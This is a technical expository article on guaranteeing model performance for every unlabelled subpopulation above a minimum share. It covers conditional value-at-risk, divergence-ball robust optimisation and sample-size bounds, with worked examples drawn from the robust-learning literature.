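# Guaranteeing performance on every unlabelled subpopulation above a minimum size

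## The problem of unlabelled groups and why they need a minimum size

A predictive model uses known information about a case, the covariates X, to predict something not yet known, the label Y. A lender's model, for instance, might take an applicant's income and credit history and output a probability of default. A loss function ℓ(θ; X, Y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one case, such as by the size of the error, or by 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's average risk is its expected loss over P, the distribution from which cases come. Since nobody knows P exactly, the standard training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on a training sample.

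A model can have a low average loss but a high loss on some part of the population. Since about 2018, researchers have sought theoretical guarantees that hold for every subpopulation above a minimum size, including those that nobody has labelled.

### What an average can hide

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, illustrate the problem with a one-variable regression, shown here without its noise for clarity. X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for 85% of cases, and between −1 and 0 for the other 15%. The label is Y = |X|, which the model predicts with a straight line through the origin, θX, and the loss is the absolute error.

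A slope of 1 fits the majority perfectly but misses every minority case by twice its size. The average loss is 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority, and the average risk is 0.15. A slope of 0 predicts zero for everybody and treats the groups equally, with an average loss of 0.5 for each, but it more than triples the average risk, to 0.5. With enough data, ERM chooses the slope of 1, because the average weights each group by its size and the majority's gain outweighs the minority's loss.

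The published version adds standard normal noise to the majority's labels, which raises the majority's loss at θ = 1 to √(2/π), about 0.80, and leaves the minority's at 1. Duchi and colleagues still give θ = 1 as the ERM solution. However, direct calculation from their stated model puts the minimum of the average risk near θ = 0.66, where the two groups' losses are almost equal (0.83 for the minority and 0.81 for the majority). The noise-free case therefore illustrates neglect better. The noise becomes important when group membership can depend partly on labels.

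Image classifiers have shown much wider gaps. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained by ERM correctly classified 97.3% of test images overall, but only 60.0% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the network had to tell blond hair from dark, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

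### Why the group labels are often missing

Sagawa and colleagues could measure those failures because they had defined the groups themselves. Many operators have no record of which group each user belongs to. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) explain that operators of systems such as speech recognition and machine translation may not ask users for sensitive demographic information, or may not know in advance which demographics need protection. Speech recognisers with high overall accuracy have made systematically more errors on minority accents, and operators rarely record a user's accent.

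In US lending the obstacle is partly legal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include self-tests and monitoring for compliance with fair-lending law, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* from the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer. The main exception is mortgages. Lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, as *Comment for 1002.5* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explains. A mortgage lender can therefore often check its model by race, while a lender outside that Act generally lacks the data to do so. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement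 Standards* does not list the ban on asking among the core changes.

Even full demographic records would leave out groups that nobody thought to define. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, but a model may perform poorly on a group defined by an eleventh attribute that no one recorded.

### What methods for known groups do

When the groups are known, the direct remedy is to minimise the largest of their risks. Sagawa and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model whose worst risk over a stated set of distributions is lowest. In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the known groups. Risk is linear in the mixing weights, so the highest risk over all mixtures equals the highest risk of any single group. Training requires a group label for every example, but the trained model makes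 predictions without them.

A large network can fit every training image perfectly, which leaves its training loss near zero in every group and gives group DRO nothing to rebalance. Worst-group accuracy on the celebrity faces therefore stayed at 41.1% at first. With training stopped early, before the network could fit everything, group DRO reached 88.3% on the faces and 86.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 25.0% and 6.7% for ERM under the same early stopping. Average accuracy fell by one to three percentage points. Methods that work without group labels have the same difficulty with perfectly fitted data, since they too give more weight to large training losses.

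Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014) had pursued a related aim for linear regression in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*. Their maximin effects are the coefficients that maximise the lowest explained variance across the groups. This coefficient vector is the weighted average of the groups' own coefficient vectors that lies closest to the origin, with distance measured using the covariates' second moments. The method tends to set a covariate's coefficient to zero if the covariate raises the outcome in some groups and lowers it in others.

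Meinshausen and Bühlmann start with known groups but also treat unknown ones. For these, they divide the data into blocks, or draw groups at random, and apply the same estimator. Their recovery guarantee then requires that, for each coefficient vector that affects the answer, at least one constructed group contains only observations with that vector. This is plausible for data in time order, where consecutive observations tend to share a coefficient vector. It can be extremely unlikely for unordered data. For example, a random draw of 20 observations lies wholly inside a 15% minority with probability of about 3 in 10¹⁷.

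*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows for error or drift in each group's distribution as well as in the mix of groups. It still requires a list of known groups and provides no guarantee for a group missing from that list.

### Describing a group by its size alone

To cover unlisted groups, the theory makes no attempt to say who is in them. A distribution Q is a latent subpopulation of P if

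P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′

for some share a and some other distribution Q′. A fraction a of cases comes from Q and the rest from Q′, and no record shows which case came from where. The guarantee covers every Q whose share a is at least α, the minimum fraction.

An equivalent form of this definition is easier to calculate with. Subpopulations of share at least α are exactly the reweightings of P that multiply no case by more than 1/α, which is about 6.7 for α = 0.15. If Q has share a ≥ α, then aQ never exceeds P, so the density ratio dQ/dP, the factor by which Q over-represents or under-represents each kind of case, is at most 1/a and hence at most 1/α. Conversely, if dQ/dP never exceeds 1/α, then the remainder (P − αQ)/(1 − α) is never negative and has total mass one, so it is a proper distribution and can serve as Q′.

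The definition does not require members of Q to have a recognisable trait in common. In a dataset of 1,000 records, any 150 of them form a subpopulation with a share of 0.15. There are far too many such subsets to check one by one, but the worst is easy to find because it consists of the 150 records with the largest losses, and its risk is the average of those losses.

### Why there must be a minimum

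If losses are never negative, the average risk already gives a crude bound on the risk of every group. The average is a times the risk on Q plus (1 − a) times the risk on Q′, so the risk on Q is at most the average risk divided by a. In the noise-free regression, where the average is 0.15, the bound for a 15% group is 0.15/0.15 = 1, which equals the minority's loss under ERM. The bound becomes useless as the group shrinks, since the same average gives a bound of 15 for a 1% group.

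Optimising directly for the worst group does not solve the problem unless groups have a minimum size. Without one, Q could concentrate on an arbitrarily small fraction of cases around the worst prediction, and the worst-case risk would be the largest loss that can occur. For a classifier whose loss is 1 for an error, the worst-case risk is 1 if any error has positive probability. For absolute error with normally distributed noise, it is infinite. Almost all models would therefore have the same worst-case risk, even if they performed very differently on sizeable groups.

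Sampling is also a problem, because a group that makes up one case in a thousand has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. Hashimoto and colleagues note that no algorithm can control the risk of a group whose chance of appearing in the sample is close to zero. They were concerned with a feedback loop in which users who get poor results leave and contribute no further data, which makes the next model worse for people like them. In one of their simulations, two groups begin with 1,000 users each and ERM serves both well. Random fluctuations then upset this balance, and after 500 rounds of retraining almost nobody from one group remains, so a group that is above the minimum fraction when a system is launched may later fall below it.

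The modeller has to assume a value for α because the data don't record the groups. At α = 1, the only subpopulation is P itself, so the worst-case risk is the average risk. Smaller values protect smaller groups and allow more extreme reweightings.

A very small α can make the worst-case risk enormous without ruining the fitted model. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider estimating a single centre for data that come from several hidden populations, each with the same normal noise around its own mean. Suppose there are two populations on a line, with 90% of the data around 0 and 10% around 10, and the loss is half the squared distance. At α = 1 the best estimate is the overall mean, 1. As α falls towards zero, the worst-case risk grows without limit, but the estimate that minimises it approaches the midpoint,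 5, which is also what someone who knew both groups would choose to minimise the larger of their risks. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar limit for linear regression. They describe both examples as stylised, and the result depends heavily on the normal noise, so it is better read as an intuition about what a small α is meant to achieve than as a reason to set α near zero.

### Selecting on covariates, or on labels as well

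A minimum size does not specify what is allowed to determine whether a case belongs to Q, and everything later in the theory depends on this.

Group membership can depend on covariates alone, as in "applicants under 25 with short credit histories". Within such a group, people with given covariates default exactly as often as people with the same covariates in the population as a whole. The worst expected loss over these groups is called the marginal worst-case risk. If membership can depend on both covariates and labels, the class also includes groups such as "applicants under 25 who went on to default". The worst expected loss over this larger class is called the joint worst-case risk, and it is always at least as large as the marginal worst-case risk.

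The two can differ greatly when labels are noisy. Suppose every label is a fair coin toss and the model always guesses heads. Any group selected on covariates has an error rate of 50%. If labels may enter the selection, the cases that came up tails form a subpopulation with an error rate of 100%. They make up half the population, and no model could have predicted them better. The same problem arises in the noisy version of the regression example, where Duchi and colleagues found that the joint worst case consisted mostly of majority cases with unlucky noise, so little of the extra weight went to the minority.

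Selecting on covariates alone risks being too optimistic, because it assumes that the same input has the same distribution of labels in every group. Duchi and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate when human annotators produce the label from the covariates, but doubt it for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. If the covariate is the type of crime and the hidden group is defined by race, unmeasured income and location may make reoffending rates differ between groups even for the same crime.

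### Where the theory came from

The central quantity, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), comes from finance. It is the average of a portfolio's largest losses, those beyond a chosen probability level. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000) showed how to choose a portfolio that minimises it. Researchers in control theory and econometrics had meanwhile been designing decisions for the worst distribution within some distance of a reference model. The 2014 maximin work introduced heterogeneous groups, and *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) later connected that work to group DRO by describing the maximin effect as a group distributionally robust model.

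Two machine-learning papers from 2018 applied worst-case optimisation to groups without labels. Hashimoto and colleagues assumed an unknown number of hidden groups, each making up at least a known share α of the population. They minimised the worst risk over all distributions within a certain chi-squared divergence of the data, a measure based on the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. They set the radius to (1/α − 1)² to cover the smallest group. Duchi and Namkoong, whose paper appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021, studied a broader family of divergences, in which subpopulations of share at least α are a limiting case, and worked out how much data such guarantees need. Both papers let covariates and labels shift together. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong judged this joint guarantee to be often too conservative, so they developed a version in which only the covariates shift,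 which *Operations Research* published in 2023.

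## The worst subpopulation's risk is the average of the largest losses

Let Z be a fixed model's loss on a random case drawn from P. A latent subpopulation Q with share at least α has risk E[wZ], where the weight w = dQ/dP lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1 over P. The joint worst-case risk is the largest value of E[wZ] over all such weights. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) states an equivalent problem, which amounts to choosing the slice of the population with total mass α that has the highest average loss. The slice can contain no more of any kind of case than the population does.

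The natural method is to give each case the maximum weight of 1/α, starting with the largest losses and working downwards until the slice is full. The loss at which it fills is the threshold, η. A short proof shows that no other weights give a higher average loss, and also yields a formula for this maximum.

### The proof

Take any allowed weights w and any number η. Because the weights average 1,

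E[wZ] = η + E[w(Z − η)].

Write (Z − η)₊ for the excess of the loss over η, which is Z − η when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Replacing Z − η with (Z − η)₊ can only raise the right-hand side, because no weight is negative. Replacing w with its cap, 1/α, can only raise it again. Hence

E[wZ] ≤ η + E[(Z − η)₊]/α.

This holds for every allowed group and every η, so the worst-case risk is at most the minimum of the right-hand side over η.

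To show that the two are equal, choose η so that losses strictly above it have probability at most α, and losses at or above it have probability at least α. Give weight 1/α to every case above η and weight 0 to every case below. Cases exactly at η share whatever weight remains, and the choice of η ensures that this also lies between 0 and 1/α. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) constructs the maximising weights in the same way. With these weights, neither replacement changes anything. Cases above η already carry the cap, cases below it have no weight and no excess, and cases at η have Z − η = 0. Therefore

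worst-case risk = min over η of { η + E[(Z − η)₊]/α } = CVaR of Z at α.

The argument holds whatever Z measures. It gives the joint worst-case risk when Z is the loss on individual cases, and the marginal worst-case risk when Z is the conditional risk.

Rockafellar and Uryasev used calculus to prove the minimisation formula for portfolios. The derivative of the bracketed expression with respect to η is 1 − P(Z > η)/α, which is zero when exactly a share α of the losses exceeds η. Their proof assumes that no single loss value has positive probability, which is false for any finite dataset. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete losses, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) confirms that the formula holds without this assumption.

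The threshold η can also be read as the loss a case must exceed to be worth giving any of the limited total weight. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) derives the formula for a slightly relaxed version of CVaR, where η comes from the Lagrange multipliers on the total weight.

### Ten people

Suppose a population has ten equally weighted people. Five have a loss of 0.1, two have 0.2, and the other three have 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean loss is 0.32.

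| Minimum fraction α | Who is in the worst group | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everyone | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | the five largest losses | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.767 |
| 0.25 | 0.8, 1.0 and half of the person at 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | the person at 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula gives the same answer for α = 0.3. At a threshold of η = 0.5, two people's losses exceed the threshold, by 0.3 and 0.5. The mean excess over all ten people is 0.08, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.08/0.3 = 0.767. A threshold of 0.8 gives 0.867 and a threshold of 0.1 gives 0.833, both too high. Every η from 0.2 to 0.5 gives 0.767, because any value in that range separates the three largest losses from the rest.

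At α = 0.25, the group must contain two and a half people. Its risk is (1.0 + 0.8 + ½ × 0.5)/2.5 = 0.82. Simpler tail averages give the wrong risk here. The threshold is a loss of 0.5, and the average loss is 0.767 for people at or above it and 0.9 for those strictly above it. CVaR gives the correct 0.82 by weighting the threshold itself by 0.2 and the average above it by 0.8. The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the "atom" of probability at the threshold.

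Counting half a person makes sense if each of the ten people stands for many. If each stands for a thousand people with the same loss, a group can include 500 of the thousand whose loss is 0.5, and the worst-case risk is 0.82. If the ten people are the whole population, the smallest group above 25% has three members, so 0.82 slightly overstates the worst-case risk.

### What the number certifies

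If the CVaR at α = 0.3 is 0.767, every group containing at least 30% of the population has an average loss of at most 0.767. This holds even if the groups overlap or are unlabelled. The bound can't be lowered, because the worst group's average loss is exactly 0.767.

The guarantee applies to the average loss within each group, so one member can still have a loss of 1.0. It also applies to the true distribution P, so a value computed from a sample has sampling error, which depends on the amount of data.

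Groups below the minimum size still receive some protection if losses are never negative. Suppose that Q has share b, smaller than α. Adding a random selection of the remaining cases until the combined group has share α produces a group that the guarantee covers. Q makes up a fraction b/α of it, and the added cases cannot pull the total loss down. Therefore (b/α) times the risk on Q is at most the CVaR, or

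risk on Q ≤ (α/b) × CVaR at α.

For a 20% group in the ten-person population, the bound is 1.5 × 0.767 = 1.15, although the two largest losses average only 0.9. The bound is exact when everyone in the tail outside the small group has zero loss. Setting α = 1 gives the crude bound from the mean, 0.32/0.2 = 1.6. The CVaR bound is never larger than this, because the CVaR is at most the mean divided by α.

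At α = 1, every weight must equal 1, so the CVaR is the mean loss. As α approaches 0, the CVaR rises to the essential maximum, the smallest number that losses exceed with probability zero. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) notes both limits, with the scale reversed. The second limit holds because losses exceed any level t below the essential maximum with some positive probability p. Once α is no larger than p, the cases above t are numerous enough to form a covered group, and that group's average loss exceeds t.

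### Choosing the model and the threshold together

So far the model has been fixed. Training means choosing θ to make the worst-case risk as small as possible, and at first sight this is a contest in which the modeller picks θ and an adversary then picks the worst group for it. The formula turns the contest into a single minimisation, over θ and η together, of

η + E[(ℓ(θ; X, Y) − η)₊]/α.

If the loss is convex in θ, as squared or absolute error is for a linear model, this expression is convex in θ and η together. The excess is the larger of two convex functions, ℓ − η and 0, so it is convex, and averaging it and adding η preserve convexity. Any local minimum is therefore a global one. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that minimising over θ and η jointly finds a model with the smallest CVaR and a threshold for that model. The expression is not convex for neural networks, because their losses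 are not convex in their parameters, but the joint minimisation is still valid for them.

Minimising the threshold alone would be a poor substitute, because the threshold can have many local minima as a function of the portfolio and doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Rockafellar and Uryasev give an example using shares and options in two Japanese companies. After one hedge, the portfolio's 95% threshold was −205,927, meaning that the portfolio gained at least 205,927 with a probability of 95%. In the remaining 5% of cases, it lost 1,183,040 on average.

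### Larger sets of reweightings

Much of the theory does not cap the density ratio directly. It limits a divergence, which measures how far the weights stray from 1 on average. The two approaches are connected, because capped weights also have limited moments. If w never exceeds 1/α, then w² is at most w/α, and averaging gives

E[w²] ≤ 1/α.

The minimum-size set therefore lies inside the larger set of all non-negative weights with mean 1 and second moment at most 1/α. The larger set includes some weights above the cap. In the ten-person population with α = 0.3, the cap is 3.3, but the worst person's weight in the larger set can reach about 5.6 if the other nine split the remaining weight equally.

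Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to E[w(Z − η)₊] gives a bound that uses squared excess losses:

worst-case risk ≤ min over η of { η + √(E[(Z − η)₊²]/α) }.

For the ten people at α = 0.3, this bound is 0.801, with η near 0.15, compared with the exact value of 0.767.

The same calculation gives the smallest chi-squared ball that covers every group of share α. Since E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 1, a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough, and the worst group can lie at exactly that radius. Hashimoto and colleagues used (1/α − 1)², which is larger whenever α is below one half. At α = 0.15, their radius is about 32, although 5.7 is enough, so their guarantee was looser than necessary.

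Duchi and Namkoong treat squares as one case of the Cressie–Read family. For an order k above 1, the divergence is the average over P of

f(w) = (wᵏ − kw + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)),

which for k = 2 is half the squared deviation of w from 1. They start from a general dual with two multipliers, one for the limit on the divergence and the other, η, for the total weight. Solving for the first leaves a formula for the worst risk over all distributions within divergence ρ of P:

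min over η of { η + c × (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*) }, with c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) and k* = k/(k − 1).

The term multiplied by c is the k*-norm of the excess loss. It raises each excess to the power k*, averages the results, and takes the k*-th root, so a larger k* gives the largest losses more influence.

The ball contains every group of share at least α if ρ = (α^(1−k) − 1)/(k(k − 1)), and c then simplifies to α^(−1/k*). For the ten people, this radius reproduces the bound of 0.801 at k = 2 and gives 0.821 at k = 1.5, where k* = 3. As k grows without limit, k* falls to 1 and the bound approaches the CVaR, 0.767. As k falls towards 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of w log w. The radius then approaches log(1/α) and the bound approaches 0.867. Smaller values of k thus give a valid but looser guarantee for the same minimum fraction. They also require the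 loss to have a finite k*-th moment, and can need far more data.

Duchi and colleagues use a bound of the same form with the larger constant 1/α, because that constant suits their method of estimating conditional risks. With squares, the bound is then 1.0 for the ten people, which is no better than the maximum.

A divergence ball also has an interpretation in terms of subpopulations. By the Kusuoka representation, its worst-case risk can be found by averaging CVaRs over α under each probability distribution in some family, then taking the largest average. A CVaR guarantee fixes one minimum size, whereas a divergence guarantee accounts for several. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) develops this into an equivalence with coherent risk measures, which finance defines by axioms such as the rule that combining two positions must not increase total risk. However,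 Duchi and Namkoong note that it is hard to say precisely which subpopulation sizes a given ball corresponds to. A modeller with a particular minimum group size in mind therefore has good reason to prefer the CVaR.

### What the best model looks like as α shrinks

Lowering α raises the worst-case risk or leaves it unchanged, but it need not change which model is best. Suppose that a linear model is correct for everyone and that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Duchi and Namkoong show that errors above any given size are then no more likely under the true coefficients than under any others. The true coefficients therefore minimise the CVaR at every α, including α = 1, where it equals the mean loss. The model with the lowest worst-case risk can differ from the model with the lowest average risk only if no single model is best in this sense, for example because hidden groups need different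 coefficients.

The two solutions differ when hidden groups have different means, as in Duchi and Namkoong's mean-estimation example. As α approaches 0, the best estimate approaches the centre of the smallest ball containing all the group means, which for two groups is the midpoint between their means. This holds for any number of groups in any dimension, and the groups' shares do not affect where the centre lies.

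The groups' shares drop out because normal tails fall so fast. As α shrinks, the threshold rises and only very large errors count. In the earlier example of two groups on a line, 90% of the data lies around 0 and 10% around 10. If the estimate is 4, a member of the minority has an error above 10 when its noise exceeds 4, while a member of the majority needs noise beyond 6, which is about 32,000 times less likely. The majority has nine times as many people, but this barely offsets the difference, so the minority dominates the tail and pulls the estimate towards 5, where the two groups are equally far away.

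The regression example works in the same way. Members of group v have normally distributed covariates with covariance Σᵥ, coefficients θᵥ and normal noise with variance σᵥ². The group's mean squared error under a model θ is

(θ − θᵥ)ᵀΣᵥ(θ − θᵥ) + σᵥ².

Each group's residuals are normal with this variance, so the group with the largest variance dominates the far tail. As α approaches 0, the solution therefore minimises the largest of these group errors, even if there are infinitely many groups. The preprint's proof says that the expected excess of a squared standard normal variable over t falls at a rate of exp(−t²/2), but the correct rate is exp(−t/2). The argument still works because the group with the largest variance dominates at either rate.

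Duchi and Namkoong also describe the solution at α = 1 as the plain average of the groups' coefficients, but in general this holds only if all groups have the same covariate covariance. For example, if two equally large groups have slopes of 0 and 1 and covariate variances of 1 and 9, least squares gives a slope of 0.9, not 0.5, because the group whose covariate varies more has more influence.

The minimax solution is not always a good compromise either. Suppose instead that both covariate variances are 1 but the noise variance is 1 in the group with slope 0 and 4 in the group with slope 1. The two errors are θ² + 1 and (θ − 1)² + 4. Their maximum is smallest at θ = 1, which is the best fit for the noisy group alone and takes no account of the other group.

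At the fixed α that a modeller actually uses, the best estimate can differ from these limits, because it depends on the groups' shares and on how much their losses overlap. In the two-group example on a line, α = 0.1 matches the minority's true share, yet direct calculation puts the best estimate near 4.2, not 5. Roughly half of the worst 10% are majority members with unlucky noise, so the group that determines the guarantee is not the hidden minority. Even at α = 0.01, the best estimate is only about 4.6.

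The limit can change if the noise is not normal. Suppose its tails follow a power law, as they do for a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Very large errors then come almost entirely from the noise, and a shift of a few units in a group's mean barely changes how often they occur, so each group's share of the largest errors is roughly its share of the population. As α approaches 0, the best estimate in the two-group example therefore returns to the population average of 1, and the minority loses the protection it had at moderate values of α.

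## How much data the joint guarantee needs

The formulas so far treat P as known. In practice, a modeller has n independent cases drawn from P and replaces each average over P with an average over the sample. The sample CVaR is then the mean of the largest αn losses, and it can differ from the true value.

A modeller may want to do two different things with the sample. Estimation means putting a number on the worst-case risk of one fixed model. Optimisation means finding a model whose worst-case risk is close to the lowest achievable. Statisticians measure the difficulty of either task by its minimax risk, the smallest error that any procedure can guarantee over the hardest distribution in a class. Writing R(P) for a fixed model's worst-case risk under P, the minimax risk for estimation is

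min over estimators R̂ of max over P of E|R̂ − R(P)|.

For optimisation, the error is instead the amount by which the chosen model's worst-case risk exceeds the minimum over all models.

### Two populations that a sample cannot separate

A lower bound on the estimation error needs only two populations. Suppose that a model's loss is M with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is at least α, the worst group consists entirely of costly cases, and the CVaR is M. If p is smaller, the worst group contains all the costly cases and makes up its size with cases of zero loss, so costly cases form a fraction p/α of it. Hence

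CVaR = M × min(p/α, 1).

Now let p be α in one population and α − δ in the other. Their CVaRs differ by Mδ/α, so dividing by α magnifies a small difference in probability. All the evidence about p lies in the number of costly cases in the sample, which has a standard deviation of √(nα(1 − α)) when p = α. If the expected counts in the two populations differ by only one standard deviation, nobody can reliably tell which population produced the sample. That happens at δ = √(α(1 − α)/n), where the gap between the CVaRs is

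M√((1 − α)/(αn)).

With α = 0.05, n = 10,000 and M = 1, the first population produces 500 costly cases on average and the second about 478, with a standard deviation of about 22. The CVaRs are 1 and 0.956, a gap of 0.044, and the two distributions of the count overlap by about 61%. Whatever the count, an estimate's distances from the two CVaRs add up to at least 0.044, so in one of the populations the average error is at least 0.044 × 0.61/2, or about 0.013. This bound applies to any estimator, though more data or a smaller range of losses would lower it.

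The product αn acts as an effective sample size. Only about 500 of the 10,000 cases fall in the worst 5%, so the error is of the order of 1/√500. Reducing α from 0.05 to 0.0125 therefore requires about four times as much data for the same accuracy. Bringing the expression down to 0.01 requires 190,000 cases at α = 0.05 and 990,000 at α = 0.01.

When α is above one half, choosing p near one half gives a stronger bound, of order M/(2α√n). At α = 1, this is the usual error in estimating an ordinary mean.

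### Choosing a model has the same difficulty

A model can be good even if the estimate of its risk is inaccurate. In the earlier case of a correct linear model with symmetric, single-peaked noise, ordinary least squares can find the best coefficients for every α without treating the tail separately. Duchi and Namkoong note that the robust estimator may be less efficient in this case.

In some problems, optimisation is also as hard as estimation. Duchi and Namkoong construct one with the loss θX, where the modeller chooses θ and X is usually −1 but occasionally a small positive number. θ is like the stake in a bet, and a negative loss is a win. For the CVaR, suppose that a full stake of θ = 1 usually wins 1 and otherwise loses 0.022.

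If losing cases make up 5% of the population, the worst 5% contains only losing cases. Any positive stake then raises the CVaR, so θ = 0 is best. If losing cases make up only 4.78% of the population, winners fill the remaining 4.4% of the worst group. They win so much more than the others lose that the CVaR of a full stake is about −0.023, and θ = 1 is best. These are the same two probabilities as before, so a sample of 10,000 does not reliably distinguish them. A stake of one half falls short of the best choice by about 0.011 in each population, and no other fixed stake does better in both. This shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the estimation error, 1/√(αn).

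### How close the sample CVaR comes

The sample CVaR achieves this rate for bounded losses. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved a separate inequality for each direction of error. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate both for losses between a and b with a continuous distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now denotes the chance of failure, the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by no more than

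(b − a)√(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)).

This bound matters most for safety because it limits how far the sample estimate can fall below the true risk. It scales as 1/√(αn), like the lower bound. Brown's bound on how far the estimate can exceed the true risk is (b − a)/α × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which grows faster as α shrinks. A later analysis by Wang and Gao removed that extra growth, according to *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*.

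The sample CVaR also tends to understate the true value, because it is a minimum over η of a sample average, and the expected value of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the expected values. In the two-valued example with p = α, the sample CVaR never exceeds the true value of 1 and averages about 0.983.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, compute an upper bound from the sorted losses. The bound amounts to replacing the lowest-loss cases in the sample's worst group with cases at the largest possible loss. The replaced cases make up a share s = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of the whole sample. For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, s is 0.0122, so at α = 0.05 about a quarter of the worst group is replaced. Unlike Brown's inequality, this bound does not require the losses to have a lower limit or a continuous distribution.

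The added margin is at most (b − a)s/α, which again grows like 1/α. Comparing the two formulas at 95% confidence shows that the newer upper bound is never looser than Brown's for α above about 0.073, whatever the sample size. At smaller α it can be looser. For example, with 10,000 cases and α = 0.01, s exceeds α, so the newer bound is the maximum loss. Thomas and Learned-Miller report that their bound was significantly tighter in most of their experiments.

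Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 test cases. At α = 0.05 its sample CVaR is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, an estimated error rate of 40% in the worst group. With 95% confidence, Brown's inequality puts the true figure below 0.60 (after adding negligible noise to make the losses continuous), and the sorted-loss bound puts it below 0.64. Because each loss is 0 or 1, one can instead divide a binomial confidence limit on the overall error rate by α, which gives about 0.45. The general bounds have the right rate in n, but their constants can make them loose.

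### Divergence balls can need far more data

Duchi and Namkoong prove corresponding results for the Cressie–Read balls. For losses between 0 and M, the error in estimating the worst-case risk, and the excess risk of the model that minimises its sample version, are both at most of order

n^(−1/max(k*, 2)),

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the ball. For k of 2 or more, k* is at most 2 and the rate is the usual n^(−1/2). For k below 2, k* exceeds 2 and the rate is slower. Their lower bounds have the same powers of n for both tasks, so the slow rates are a property of the problem and no better algorithm can remove them.

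A very rare loss shows where the slowness comes from. Take the smallest ball of order k that contains every group of share α. If the loss is M with probability p, and p is below α, the worst-case risk over this ball is at most

M(p/α)^(1/k*),

and for very small p it is at least a constant multiple of this. The root makes rare events matter much more. Under the CVaR, where k* = 1, a loss with probability one in a million adds almost nothing, because the density ratio cannot exceed 1/α. A ball with small k allows a few cases to have enormous weights, provided that they are rare enough.

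Suppose the loss is always 0 in one population, while in another it is M with probability 1/(4n) and 0 otherwise. About 78% of samples of size n from the second population contain only zeros, so they look exactly like samples from the first. But the worst-case risk is 0 in the first population and roughly M(1/(4αn))^(1/k*) in the second. An estimator gives the same estimate for both when the sample contains only zeros, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, by an amount that shrinks at the rate n^(−1/k*).

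The table shows the effect with a maximum loss of 1. The rates in the second and third columns leave out constants, including those that depend on α. The last column gives the actual worst-case risk at α = 0.05 when a loss of 1 occurs once in a million cases.

| Order k | Rate | Rate at n = 1,000,000 | Cases for the rate to reach 0.01 | Risk from a one-in-a-million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (CVaR) | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.00002 |
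| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 1 million | 0.023 |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 0.063 | 10 billion | 0.073 |

At k = 1.25, halving the error takes 32 times as much data. The Kullback–Leibler ball, the limit as k falls to 1, requires even more. Its divergence function grows more slowly than tᵏ for every k above 1, so the lower bound for general divergences rules out an error that shrinks as any fixed power of n. With α = 0.05, the one-in-a-million loss has a worst-case risk of about 0.26 over that ball.

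The slow rates apply to balls with k below 2, so these results do not mean that protecting unlabelled groups always requires impractical amounts of data. For the minimum-size set itself, which is the limit of large k, the error for bounded losses shrinks with n at the same rate as for an ordinary average, but is larger by the factor 1/√α. Duchi and Namkoong's estimation bound is consistent with this. For the ball that covers groups of share α, one of the bound's two terms is a constant multiple of M√((1 − α)/(αn))/k*, the expression from the two-population argument, and this term dominates for large k.

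Their upper bound is much less informative about how the error depends on α. It contains the square of the constant c from the dual formula, which is 1/α at k = 2, where the lower bound has only 1/√α. For α = 0.05, n = 10,000 and a maximum loss of 1, the upper bound on the error is about 21 at 95% confidence, although no error can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only with more than six million cases. The theorem establishes how the error shrinks with n, but it can't be used to certify a model on a dataset of ordinary size.
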